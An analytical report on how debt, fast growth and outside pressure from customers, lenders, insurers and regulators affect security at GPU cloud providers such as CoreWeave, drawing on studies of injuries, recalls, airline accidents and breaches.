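An accusation that growth caused a breach is only weak evidence that it did. As a rough guess, suppose somebody blames growth for 90% of the breaches it caused and 60% of those it didn't, because the company was growing anyway. The accusation should then raise the odds that growth was the cause by a factor of only 1.5, which would move someone from 50% to 60%. The details of a case can be better evidence than the accusation. For example, the dates in Sky Mavis's post-mortem are stronger evidence than its apology.

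Hindsight adds to the problem. In the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that knowing how a story ended makes people think the ending was more predictable. The Struts flaw was one of many that Equifax had to deal with in March 2017, and it looks like an obvious priority now because we know that hackers used it.

This criticism is fair for the patch but less fair for some of the other failures. A certificate has an expiry date, a signing key has an age, and Sky Mavis knew in December 2021 that it no longer needed its emergency permission. Staff at these companies could have found all three problems without guessing what attackers would do. An auditor at a neocloud could look for similar items before a breach, such as temporary permissions from the last launch.

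These cases also provide little evidence about borrowing, because none of the companies combined very fast growth with heavy debt, as CoreWeave does. Equifax had some debt, but it was comfortably profitable and had an investment-grade rating. Sky Mavis, Vercel and Mercor raised money mainly by selling shares. Zoom went public in 2019 and had almost no debt. Rackspace owed billions but was not growing fast.

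None of these firms faced a delivery date that a lender checked every month, either. Sky Mavis came closest to the pressure of a neocloud's launch deadline when Ronin was overloaded in November 2021, because it had to act quickly and took a shortcut. But the people waiting were players, who could not call in a loan.

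## What debt does to safety and quality in other industries

The closest tests of whether debt reduces protective spending come from outside computing. Economists have studied workplace injuries, product recalls and plane crashes, using samples that include companies with no such incidents. Safety spending resembles security spending because a company pays now to prevent harm later.

### Injuries at indebted companies

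Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, combined US government injury records from 25,380 workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. Nearly 8,000 workplaces appeared more than once, so they could compare each of these with itself over time, after allowing for trends in its industry and state.

When a company had 22 cents more debt per dollar of assets (one standard deviation), the injury rate at its workplaces was 5.6% higher the next year. The average workplace had 353 employees and about 15 injuries a year, so the difference is slightly less than one injury a year. The rate of injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day was 6.5% higher.

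Injuries rose one and two years after debt did and were not linked to later debt, which suggests that debt came first. But fast growth could produce the same pattern, because it uses up cash and brings in inexperienced, overworked staff. Cohn and Wardlaw adjusted for capital spending to reduce this problem, but they still do not treat the result as strong evidence that debt causes injuries.

They therefore used three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety. For each event, they paired workplaces whose owners gained or lost money with similar workplaces whose owners did not.

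| Event | Companies that gained or lost money | Estimated effect on injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Those with foreign profits gained | 8.7% fewer | The estimate was no longer statistically significant in the main model when both workplaces in a pair had to be in the same industry |
| The credit freeze of 2007 and 2008 | Those with a lot of debt due within a year lost | 11.9% more | Injury trends at the two groups already differed |
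| Swings in oil prices, 2002 to 2009 | Oil producers gained when prices rose; the test covers their other businesses | 8.4% fewer | Only 150 workplaces, at 19 companies |

The estimates are for a change in cash flow worth nearly 15% of a company's assets, which is much more than most of these companies gained or lost. The companies that benefited from the tax holiday gained about 28% of that amount, so their injuries fell by only about 2.4%.

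All three estimates point the same way, and no single flaw easily explains them. In the tax and oil comparisons, the effect was stronger at companies with more debt. In the wider sample, however, a workplace's injuries did not rise when its owner had less cash or lower cash flow than usual, which suggests that a shortage of money is not the whole explanation.

An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small and that a company short of money may cut precautions that inspectors do not check. An indebted neocloud could similarly keep its security certifications up to date while dropping tests that no auditor asks about.

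Wardlaw told The Safety Mag that companies with cash flow problems often end up "servicing the debt at the expense of softer claims". Security work at a neocloud is a softer claim because no creditor demands it when it is late.

Lenders can also add to the pressure directly. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) links worse safety to the period after a company breaks a loan covenant, when creditors gain power over it and press for lower costs. This suggests that lenders' supervision doesn't make a company more careful in every respect. CoreWeave's lenders, though, responded to its delays by asking for monthly progress updates and a say over contract changes, which push a provider to hurry more than to cut costs.

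### Recalls and the timing of bad news

Product recalls are a closer comparison for tenants, who, like buyers of manufactured goods, can rarely inspect how their supplier works. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product and had more frequent and more severe recalls.

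To isolate the cause, Kini and colleagues used two events that reduced cash flow across whole industries, so the trouble did not start with one badly run company. They also found that, at the start of the financial crisis, companies with more debt coming due had more recalls. This agrees with the injury results from the same crisis, but it may share their weakness. Companies with a lot of debt due in 2008 may have differed from the others in ways that also affected quality.

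Companies can delay recalls. Xie (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Disclosure Timing*, found that vehicle makers postponed large safety recalls while refinancing long-term debt that was about to mature. If indebted companies delay recalls, recall records understate their problems during the delay.

A neocloud has a similar motive to stay quiet about a breach while it is raising money. CoreWeave borrowed in March, May, June and August 2026, so a breach disclosed at any time in those months would have come close to a borrowing. Nothing suggests that CoreWeave has delayed disclosing a breach, but researchers who use disclosed breaches to compare borrowers should allow for the possibility that some might.

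### Profits and plane crashes

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its expected accident rate the next year was 7.4% lower. At the typical accident rate of the early 1980s, that would be a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

Some airlines might have good managers, who both earn profits and prevent crashes. Rose tested this by comparing each airline only with its own record, and the effect became larger. This rules out permanent differences between airlines as the explanation, but not changes in management.

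The effect was clearest at the smaller airlines and absent at the largest. Accidents were too rare to confirm this difference, so Rose also examined reports of incidents (hazards short of an accident) at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. At the largest, higher profits were associated with more reports. Rose suggests that regulators may watch the biggest airlines more closely, or that lack of money may constrain them less. If neoclouds follow the same pattern, financial pressure should do more harm at small providers than at CoreWeave.

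Rose's results concern profits much more than debt. Operating margin is profit before interest, so it would miss most of the pressure on a company like CoreWeave. When Rose added interest coverage, a measure of how easily an airline could pay its lenders, the results were mixed. Small airlines with better coverage reported more incidents, and the coverage measures together were not statistically significant. Cohn and Wardlaw mention a later study by Dionne and colleagues, in which debt mattered only at airlines with negative equity (those that owed more than they owned). This is consistent with risk-shifting by owners with little left to lose.

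Rose's figures also support inexperience as an explanation. An airline with 2.5 billion more miles of flying experience had 63% fewer reported incidents, although the effect on accidents was clear only for fatal ones.

Madsen later found a more complicated link between profit and safety in a study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, announced in a Brigham Young University press release. The airlines were safest when their profits were either far above or far below target. For every 10% by which an airline missed or beat its target, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7%.

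One possible reason is that cutting corners can get managers to a target only if they are already close to it. A neocloud whose contract realization ratio was heading for 0.84 could pass the 0.85 test by opening one cluster a few days early, but one heading for 0.60 could not. If this explanation is right, researchers should look for skipped security work among providers that only just met their dates, as well as among those in the deepest trouble.

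### The cost of stopping work in a boom

Growth and debt are hard to separate in all these studies. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to separating them by studying US metal mines, whose output sells at world prices that a single mine has little influence on.

When the price of what a mine produces rises, the mine has more money to spend on safety, but each hour of stopped work also costs more in lost sales. Charles and colleagues found that higher prices substantially increased both injuries and violations of safety rules, so the cost of stopping work mattered more. Injuries fell when only a mine's cash flow increased, so lack of money also caused injuries, though it was usually the weaker cause.

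This is probably the best evidence for neoclouds, because they are also in a boom and lose income when they hold back a cluster. It favors the explanation that security suffers because delay is expensive, whether or not the company has debt. The comparison is weaker for security work that doesn't delay income, such as access reviews, which can be done while a cluster is running.

### Debt and data breaches

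*Corporate cybersecurity risk and data breaches*, by Liu and Babar, reviews 203 studies from 12 disciplines on why companies suffer breaches and describes the field as fragmented. Two studies that included debt reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

*Patterns of cybersecurity performance in corporations* (Doś, Flori and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,211 companies in the United States, Europe and China, using their 2022 security ratings from Bitsight. Bitsight scores companies from outside by looking for problems such as infected computers and badly configured servers. About 44% of the companies were rated "advanced" and the rest "intermediate". The study left out the few companies with the lowest rating.

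Companies with more debt relative to equity were less likely to have the advanced rating. A quarter of the companies had debt of about 15% of equity or less, and a quarter had 122% or more. After adjusting for profits, size, region and industry, the odds of an advanced rating were roughly a third lower at 122% than at 15%. A company with a 44% chance at the lower debt level would have about a 34% chance at the higher one.

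Doś and colleagues expected this because of debt overhang, but they also found that more profitable companies tended to have worse ratings, which a shortage of money would not explain. They think overconfidence or weaker supervision by shareholders may be the reason. Their data cover a single year, so they cannot show whether security got worse after a company borrowed. Bitsight also cannot check whether a neocloud keeps its tenants apart, because that requires an account inside the cluster.

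Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, found the opposite pattern in disclosed attacks on public companies from 2005 to 2014. The victims tended to have less debt than other companies, and very few were short of finance. They were also larger, better known and more highly valued. Companies whose boards paid attention to risk management were less likely to be victims, so supervision may matter more than the balance sheet.

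Both results can be true because a security rating mainly measures defenses, while a breach also depends on whether anyone attacks. Attackers prefer companies with something worth stealing, and those companies are often prosperous.

Breaches can also change a company's debt. Kamiya and colleagues found that after attackers took consumers' financial information, the breached companies issued more long-term debt and their credit ratings fell. By contrast, *How data breaches inform company methods and policies*, from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, describes research at the university in which companies with repeated breaches usually reduced their debt ratios. Because debt can rise or fall after a breach, a researcher who measures it then could mistake an effect of the breach for a cause.

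Share prices give some idea of how much owners lose. Kamiya and colleagues found that a cyberattack victim's shares fell by 0.76% on average over three days, and by 1.12% if the attackers took financial information. Attacks that didn't take financial information had no clear effect. CoreWeave's shares fell about 16% in a day after it disclosed a construction delay. One company's bad day is a poor comparison for an average over many companies, and the worst breaches cost shareholders far more than the average. Equifax's shares were down by almost a quarter after two months. Still, an executive could reasonably conclude from these figures that investors punish delays more than a typical breach.

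### Breaches around hospital mergers

The evidence on growth through acquisitions is better. Clement (2023), in *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals*, studied US hospital mergers from 2010 to 2022. The law requires hospitals to report breaches, so their records are more complete than those of most industries. The chance of a breach was about 6% in the period from a year before a merger closed to a year after, compared with 3% for hospitals whose mergers were still at least two years away.

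Most of the increase came from hacking. The probability of a hacking breach rose from 0.5% to 2.6%, while the rise in breaches caused by insiders could easily be chance. More than half of the extra hacking came before the deal closed, when the hospitals could not yet have connected their computer systems. Clement attributes the increase before closing to publicity, from which hackers learn that a hospital is worth attacking, and the increase after closing to incompatible systems.

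Better detection is unlikely to explain the whole early rise. A buyer inspecting a hospital before the purchase might discover old intrusions that nobody had noticed. But attacks with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until it pays, also increased, and they increased most before closing. Hospitals notice those attacks without a buyer's inspection.

The increase was smaller when the hospital being bought was financially healthy or when either party was publicly traded. Clement also found that professional investors reduced breaches before signing, which is evidence that owners looking for quick profits don't always neglect security.

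Both of Clement's explanations could apply to CoreWeave's acquisitions. Publicity may matter even more for neoclouds than for hospitals, since neoclouds announce billion-dollar loans and famous customers several times a year. An attacker who reads those announcements learns where valuable models are running, so fast growth could lead to more breaches even at a provider that had not neglected security. Clement did not study growth without acquisitions, though, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of opening new data centers.

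### Problems with counting breaches

Researchers can count only the breaches that a company notices and somebody makes public. A company with good monitoring notices more of them, so its record may look worse than that of a careless competitor. In an invented example, the attackers are twice as likely to succeed each time they attack the indebted company:

| | Famous company with little debt | Obscure company with heavy debt |
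|---|---|---|
| Serious attacks per year | 10 | 4 |
| Chance that each one succeeds | 2% | 4% |
| Chance of at least one breach in a year | 18% | 15% |
| Share of breaches that become public | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of at least one public breach in a year | 15% | 8% |

Someone who saw only the last row would conclude that heavy debt halves the risk.

Rose's airline data show how large such errors can be. International flights had about 35% more accidents than comparable domestic flights but only 1% to 5% as many reported incidents. A crash is hard to conceal, but US regulators probably heard less about near misses abroad. Most security failures are more like near misses than crashes, because the machines keep working.

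For neoclouds, tests like those by SemiAnalysis avoid much of this problem because the testers look for flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. Outside ratings also help, though Bitsight's doesn't avoid the problem completely because it is based partly on publicly disclosed breaches.

### How far the results apply to neoclouds

The studies of injuries and recalls mostly treat all debt alike. But a company may owe a lot because it has been losing money, or because it has borrowed against a customer contract that will repay the loan. Neocloud debt is mainly the second kind, so it should cause less of the cash shortage that Cohn and Wardlaw describe, as long as clusters open on time.

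A borrower with a five-year loan at 8%, repaid in equal installments, repays about 17% of the principal in the first year. At the companies that suffered in the credit freeze, debt worth 5.8% of assets was due within a year. The first figure is a share of the loan and the second a share of assets, but together they suggest that a neocloud whose customer stopped paying could run short of cash quickly. The results from the credit freeze therefore apply better to CoreWeave after its bonds fell in October 2026 than to CoreWeave a year earlier. If security responds as slowly as injuries did, the effects would appear in 2027 and 2028, and the tests that SemiAnalysis ran between April and July 2026 would have been too early to find them.

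Employers pay for much of the harm that poor safety does to workers, through lost working time and the higher wages that people demand for dangerous jobs. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury costs the company $99,000, though they warn that the figure is rough. Tenants who cannot test a cluster's security do not know to demand a lower price when it is poor. A provider under financial pressure may therefore keep more of what it saves by neglecting security than an employer keeps by neglecting safety.

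Factory managers also learn of their mistakes sooner than cloud providers do. If they cut maintenance and more people get hurt, they see it in the injury log within months and can reverse the cut. A provider that stops checking tenant isolation may see no change for years. Financial pressure could therefore damage security more than it damages workplace safety, even though the damage to security would be harder to measure.

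If debt affects security only as much as it affects injuries, the effect will be very hard to detect. The 5.6% increase in injuries is about a tenth of the normal variation in a single workplace's injury rate over time. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small in security flaws, a researcher would need to compare roughly 600 providers. S&P Global had identified 54 neoclouds by April 2025, so even an audit of every neocloud would probably miss it.

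## How customers, lenders, insurers and regulators push for more security

A neocloud faces pressure from outsiders as well as from debt and delivery dates. Customers can leave, lenders depend on those customers' payments, insurers cover part of the damage from a breach, and regulators can impose fines. If these outsiders could see which security steps a launch team had skipped, and could penalize the provider for it, the provider would have much less reason to skip them.

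### What large customers can demand

The largest customers come closest to doing this. Under CoreWeave's May 2025 contract with OpenAI, OpenAI may scan CoreWeave's systems for weaknesses and try to break in. OpenAI must take reasonable precautions and share the results promptly, and any outage the tests cause does not count against CoreWeave's service targets. A launch team that left a default password in place would have to consider that the customer might find it.

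OpenAI can also ask for stricter security than the contract currently requires. CoreWeave has to provide it unless the request is technologically or commercially impracticable, and OpenAI pays the cost plus a margin. Owners may refuse to pay for security themselves if they expect lenders to get much of the benefit, but they have no reason to refuse when the customer pays and they earn a profit.

Meta's contract with CoreWeave gives the customer different powers.

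| | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for extra features | CoreWeave must agree unless the request is impracticable | CoreWeave may choose to agree, for a fee |
| CoreWeave's use of the customer's data | Only where the law or an authority requires it | Mainly to provide the service or comply with the law |
| Response to a security failure | CoreWeave consults OpenAI on a plan to prevent another | Meta can cut off CoreWeave's access to its data |
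| Deletion | CoreWeave must have a policy of retaining nothing | Meta can ask for deletion when the contract ends |

Both contracts limit what other tenants can learn. OpenAI's test results are generally CoreWeave's confidential information, so OpenAI could not freely warn another tenant about a flaw that affected them both. Under Meta's contract, CoreWeave needs Meta's written approval before telling anyone else, including regulators and the press, about a breach involving Meta's data, unless the law requires disclosure. Clauses like this make the lack of known breaches at the largest neoclouds even weaker evidence of good security.

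A breach could be very expensive for the provider. The limits on CoreWeave's liability in the OpenAI contract do not apply to gross negligence or breaches of confidentiality. If someone stole OpenAI's model weights, OpenAI's lawyers would therefore have good reason to argue that CoreWeave had known about the weakness and failed to fix it. A list of postponed repairs, which any careful launch team should keep, could become their best evidence. This risk should encourage a provider to finish the repairs, but it might also discourage staff from recording them.

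A startup that rents a single server usually has to accept standard terms. It can run the free audit tool that Nanos and colleagues publish, but the tool can't show who holds the provider's keys or how staff update firmware. Small tenants may benefit from security improvements that large tenants demand, but only where they use the same systems. When an AI lab insists on its own bare-metal cluster and a separate network, the improvements may be limited to that cluster.

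### Whether a customer can afford to leave

A customer has the most power before it signs. Once it has prepaid for capacity, leaving could put that money at risk. If a provider went bankrupt while a customer had $500 million of unused prepayments, and ordinary creditors recovered 40% of what they were owed, the customer would lose $300 million. Under DDTL 5.0, the borrowing subsidiary defaults if a customer contract ends completely, so a customer that left over poor security could help cause a bankruptcy in which it lost much of its prepayment.

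CoreWeave's agreement for that loan exempts partial notices of termination, so a customer could threaten to cancel one cluster without putting the loan in default. That threat is more believable than a threat to leave altogether. A customer would also keep some of its power by paying in installments, each due only after the provider passes a security test, whereas a single large prepayment mostly binds the customer to the provider.

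When GPUs are scarce, customers have even less leverage to demand security. Suppose a lab expects a new model to earn $100 million a month, and a badly secured cluster adds a 1% risk of a theft that would cost $1 billion. The added risk costs the lab $10 million on average, while waiting a month for a safer cluster would cost it $100 million, so it would rather take the badly secured one now. It can still insist on security measures that don't delay delivery, such as read-only access for the provider's staff. But the lab wants the launch team to hurry as much as the lenders do.

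### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 examine

Customers who cannot test a provider's security themselves often ask for certificates or reports such as SOC 2, for which an independent accounting firm examines a company's controls against published criteria. The criteria always cover security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

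ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To be certified, a company must assess its risks, choose controls to address them, and show auditors that it follows its own process. The auditors return every year and repeat the full assessment every three years. CoreWeave aligns its security programs with both standards and requires the data centers where it rents space to comply with them, according to the annual report passage reproduced by Board Cybersecurity.

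A certified provider can still fail to keep its tenants apart. The provider decides which systems the certification audit covers and writes most of the controls itself. An auditor may confirm that a manager approved every network change without checking whether one tenant can reach another. A data center that opened last month may not be covered until the next audit.

Auditors also rely on samples. Suppose that 40 of a provider's 1,000 servers still have a default password, and the auditor picks 25 at random to check. The auditor has about a 36% chance of finding no default passwords, while a script could check all 1,000 servers.

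Certificates are probably most useful for routine work that a company can easily neglect while it doubles in size, such as removing the accounts of people who have left. They are much less useful for the network and firmware settings that a rushed launch can leave undone.

### What lenders look at

Lenders can lose more than anyone if a neocloud's customers leave, and they have some power to investigate. Under DDTL 5.0, the lenders' agent can send people to inspect the subsidiary's records and properties, and the subsidiary pays for one visit a year. But the agreement describes a visual inspection, which would not reveal a missing partition key.

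The loan's paperwork may improve security more than the visits do. With each set of quarterly or annual accounts, an officer must certify compliance with the customer contracts. If those contracts contain security standards like OpenAI's, the officer is also certifying compliance with those standards. A materially false certificate can put the loan in default if nobody corrects it within 30 days, so a cautious officer would ask the security team for evidence before signing.

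A tenant's lawsuit could also threaten the loan. The subsidiary defaults if it leaves more than $40 million of final court judgments unpaid for 60 days, not counting what insurance covers. If a tenant won $100 million after a breach and insurance covered $70 million, the remaining $30 million would be below the threshold. If insurance covered only $50 million, the subsidiary would have to pay at least $10 million of the rest within 60 days to avoid default.

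The loan's data protection clause helps AI labs less because it concerns laws on personal data, and a thief who copied only model weights might not have accessed any personal data.

Lenders could also ask an independent security tester to report on each new cluster, much as they had CoreWeave ask a construction consultant to confirm its progress after the delays of 2025. But if they withheld money until the cluster passed, a failed test would cut off funding in the middle of a building program. Raising the interest rate until the provider fixed the problem would be safer for both sides.

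Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented the two lead banks, describes DDTL 5.0 as the first publicly syndicated loan of its kind, so investors can trade shares of it. Investors who can sell have less reason to study the borrower's security. The loan's price would probably fall after a serious breach, but that warning would come too late to prevent the breach.

Lenders to DDTL 5.5, the August 2026 loan, have a stronger reason to care about security. The loan outlasts the average customer contract behind it (CoreWeave, 2026), so full repayment may depend on customers renewing. They are less likely to renew if the provider has a reputation for poor isolation between tenants.

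Credit ratings appear to depend little on differences in security. Moody's rated CoreWeave's DDTL 5.0 loan Ba2, five steps below the A3 on the loan CoreWeave closed two months earlier. CoreWeave runs the clusters behind both loans, so the gap presumably reflects the customers' finances and the loan terms.

Rating agencies respond to expensive breaches, though slowly. In May 2019, 20 months after Equifax disclosed its 2017 breach, Moody's lowered its outlook on the company from stable to negative because of the breach's costs.

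### What insurers ask and what they leave out

Insurers have to judge a company's security before anything goes wrong. They typically use questionnaires to ask whether staff need more than a password to log in, how quickly the company installs patches, and whether it keeps backups that an intruder cannot reach. If the answers are bad, the insurer can raise the premium or refuse cover.

A company that gives wrong answers on an insurer's security questionnaire can lose its coverage. In 2022, Travelers, a US insurer, sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, a manufacturer that had overstated its use of multifactor authentication, and the manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. Staff at a neocloud could make the same mistake unintentionally if they had lost track of how they set up an older cluster. Answers also go out of date quickly at a provider that doubles in size within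 a year.

CoreWeave has cyber insurance, but such policies rarely cover all the costs of a breach. Many exclude liability that a company has only because it accepted it in a contract, so they might not cover some of a neocloud's promises to its customers. Customers' own policies often exclude the market value of stolen trade secrets, which could include model weights.

Coverage limits can also be small compared with the damage. Equifax had $125 million of cyber insurance at the time of its 2017 data breach. By early 2019, the breach had cost it about $1.4 billion, including new security technology, so the insurance covered roughly 9%. At a neocloud, a breach could also cause large losses for tenants.

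Insurance can even weaken the incentive to spend on security. In the earlier hypothetical example, a debt-free provider that would lose $50 million in a breach should spend about $2.2 million on security. If an insurer covered $40 million of that loss and charged the same premium however secure the provider was, the provider should spend only about $0.4 million. A premium that fell as security improved would restore the incentive, but to set one, the insurer would have to measure how well the provider separates its tenants, which it can't do with a questionnaire.

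The tenants' insurers may have more at stake than the provider's insurer. An insurer that covers 50 customers of the same neocloud could face 50 claims after one isolation failure, so it has good reason to pay for a proper test of the neocloud's isolation and share the results with the customers it covers.

### Duties under EU, UK and US rules

| Rules | Companies covered | Main duties | Fines | Status |
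|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2 directive | Medium and large cloud and data center companies | Manage security risks; warn the authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours and give details within 72 | For large cloud companies, the maximum must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | National laws were due by October 2024, but many countries were late |
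| UK: Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 | Cloud companies, except small ones | Manage security risks; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Up to £17 million | In force |
| UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Adds data centers, managed service providers and critical suppliers | Adds a first warning within 24 hours | Up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Introduced in November 2025; most new duties depend on further regulations |
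| US: Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules | Companies with publicly traded shares | Disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material; describe security management every year | Depends on the violation | In force since 2023 |

NIS2 covers engineering in the most detail. A 2024 EU regulation spells out its requirements for cloud companies, which must divide their networks into zones, test their security and manage patches. These requirements cover several steps that companies can skip in a rushed launch. NIS2 also requires directors to approve the security measures, and EU countries must be able to hold directors liable for violations.

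Enforcement has lagged behind the directive. In May 2025, the European Commission formally warned 19 countries that they had not fully adopted it. One was the Netherlands, where Nebius has its headquarters.

Smaller providers also get less supervision under NIS2. The authorities can inspect a large cloud company at any time, but they generally act against a medium-sized one only after seeing evidence of a problem. A company with fewer than 50 employees can fall outside the directive if its annual revenue is no more than €10 million, even if its GPUs are worth far more. A neocloud could easily be in that position during its first year, when its staff have the least experience.

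A fine of 2% of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue would be about $100 million. At the rate it reported in 2026, CoreWeave accrues that much interest expense in about 11 days. Regulators also rarely impose the maximum fine.

SEC rules require companies to give investors information, but they do not specify how to secure clusters. The four-day deadline for disclosing an incident starts only when the company decides the incident is material, which depends on its importance to investors rather than tenants. In November 2025, the SEC dropped its best-known lawsuit over cybersecurity disclosures, against the software company SolarWinds, so executives may worry less about enforcement than they did when the rules were new.

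Banks have stricter requirements than many other customers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, financial companies' contracts for critical technology services must give them the right to inspect and audit the provider. Financial companies are among the customers behind DDTL 5.5. A neocloud that wants more of them in Europe will have to allow audits, regardless of what its lenders want.

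### When lenders take over or sell the machines

A bankrupt provider may keep its servers running. Core Scientific, a cryptocurrency miner that also ran data centers for other companies, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022. It operated throughout the bankruptcy and emerged in January 2024, and CoreWeave later became one of its largest customers. Lenders usually want a bankrupt provider to keep operating, because a working cluster with a paying tenant is worth more than used GPUs that have been uninstalled. Under DDTL 5.0, the subsidiary must seek letters from certain landlords that would let the lenders take over data center leases.

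The subsidiary that owns the GPUs relies on its parent for services under a management agreement. If the parent failed, the lenders could end up with thousands of servers and no security team. If the agreement ended, the subsidiary would have 90 days to replace it before the loss counted as a default.

How the parent charges for security staff may determine whether they get paid in the meantime. Customers' money goes first to the subsidiary's operating expenses, then to fees, interest and principal. The parent can recover the actual cost of operating expenses at the first step, but its other charges under the management agreement come after the debt payments. If the monitoring team's wages were one of those other charges, the lenders would get their money first.

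Experienced engineers may leave before anyone misses a payment, particularly if much of their pay was in shares that have lost their value. Those who stay have to keep intruders out while helping administrators find a buyer. When 2e2, a British company that hosted other businesses' data, collapsed in early 2013, its administrators asked customers for about £960,000 to keep the data centers running. They warned that returning everyone's data could take up to 16 weeks.

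OpenAI's contract lets it terminate if CoreWeave goes bankrupt, but US bankruptcy law generally stops customers from using such clauses. If the contract ends, CoreWeave must keep providing the service under the usual contract terms for a transition period, whose length is confidential. Its duties to delete data and protect confidential information continue after that.

Selling the equipment creates a different risk, because a server's drives, unlike its GPUs' memory, keep their contents when the power goes off. If CoreWeave terminates the OpenAI contract, for instance because OpenAI has not paid, it must remove OpenAI's technology and confidential information from the servers before selling them. A lender that seized the servers first might not consider itself bound by that promise, or might not know what was on them.

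NCIX, a Canadian computer retailer, went bankrupt in 2017, and the next year a security researcher found its servers for sale online with customers' unencrypted records still on them. Solvent companies make this mistake too. In 2022, Morgan Stanley's wealth management business paid $35 million to settle SEC charges after a moving company it had hired sold old equipment containing customers' data. Another part of Morgan Stanley is the agent for the lenders in DDTL 5.0.

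A tenant can protect itself by encrypting its drives with keys it keeps elsewhere. If the provider fails, the tenant can destroy the keys, and whoever buys the drives won't be able to read them. This works only if the tenant sets up encryption before storing anything valuable and no copy of the keys is left on the server.
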